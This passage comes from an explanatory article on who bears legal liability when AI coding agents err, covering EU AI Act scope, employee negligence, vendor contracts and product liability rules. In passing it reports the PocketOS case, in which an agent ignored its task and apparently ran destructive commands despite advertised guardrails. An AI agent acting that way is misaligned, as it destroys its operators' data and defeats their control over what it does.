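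Ordinary coding assistants almost certainly fall outside these rules. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* summarizes the listed uses, which include employment, education, migration and access to essential services. Writing software isn't on the list. An assistant also doesn't usually count as a safety component of a product, because the July amendment excludes systems intended only for user assistance or automation.

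The software that engineers build with an assistant may still be high-risk. If the shop's engineers have an agent write a program that ranks job applicants, that program needs automatic logs, although the Act doesn't require a log of the session that produced it. The Act also requires every company that uses AI at work, including an ordinary coding assistant, to take measures to support its staff's AI literacy. The 90-day training plan would probably count as such a measure.

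### Who pays

The shop has to refund the $24,000, whoever wrote the code, because customers bought from the shop. It can't pass that responsibility to the agent. When Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

Engineer 07 is unlikely to owe the shop anything. Employers generally bear the cost of mistakes employees make at work, though the rules vary by country. In Germany, for example, an employee normally pays nothing for slight negligence and shares the loss for ordinary negligence, but may have to pay most or all of it for gross negligence. A trail showing that a standing rule allowed the edit would help the engineer. A freelancer may be in a weaker position because the contract may make them responsible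 for faults.

The shop's claim against the vendor would depend mainly on their contract, and such contracts often limit what the vendor has to pay. The vendor would also point out that the agent stayed within its permissions and that the shop approved the change. PocketOS had a stronger complaint, since its agent ignored its task and Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands. But Cursor and Railway could each have blamed the other, or blamed PocketOS for leaving the token in a file. Crane had contacted lawyers before Railway recovered the data.

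The EU's revised product liability rules won't help much in either case. They cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and let people claim for injury, damage to personal property and loss of personal data caused by a defective product. They don't compensate a company for lost business data, or customers for a double charge. Where the rules do apply, records matter a great deal, because a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the maker doesn't, the court will presume the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise.

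Most employers will therefore have to protect themselves through the contract. Before signing, they can ask how long the vendor keeps its own logs, how quickly it will hand them over after a failure, and whether its limit on damages still applies if an advertised safeguard doesn't work.
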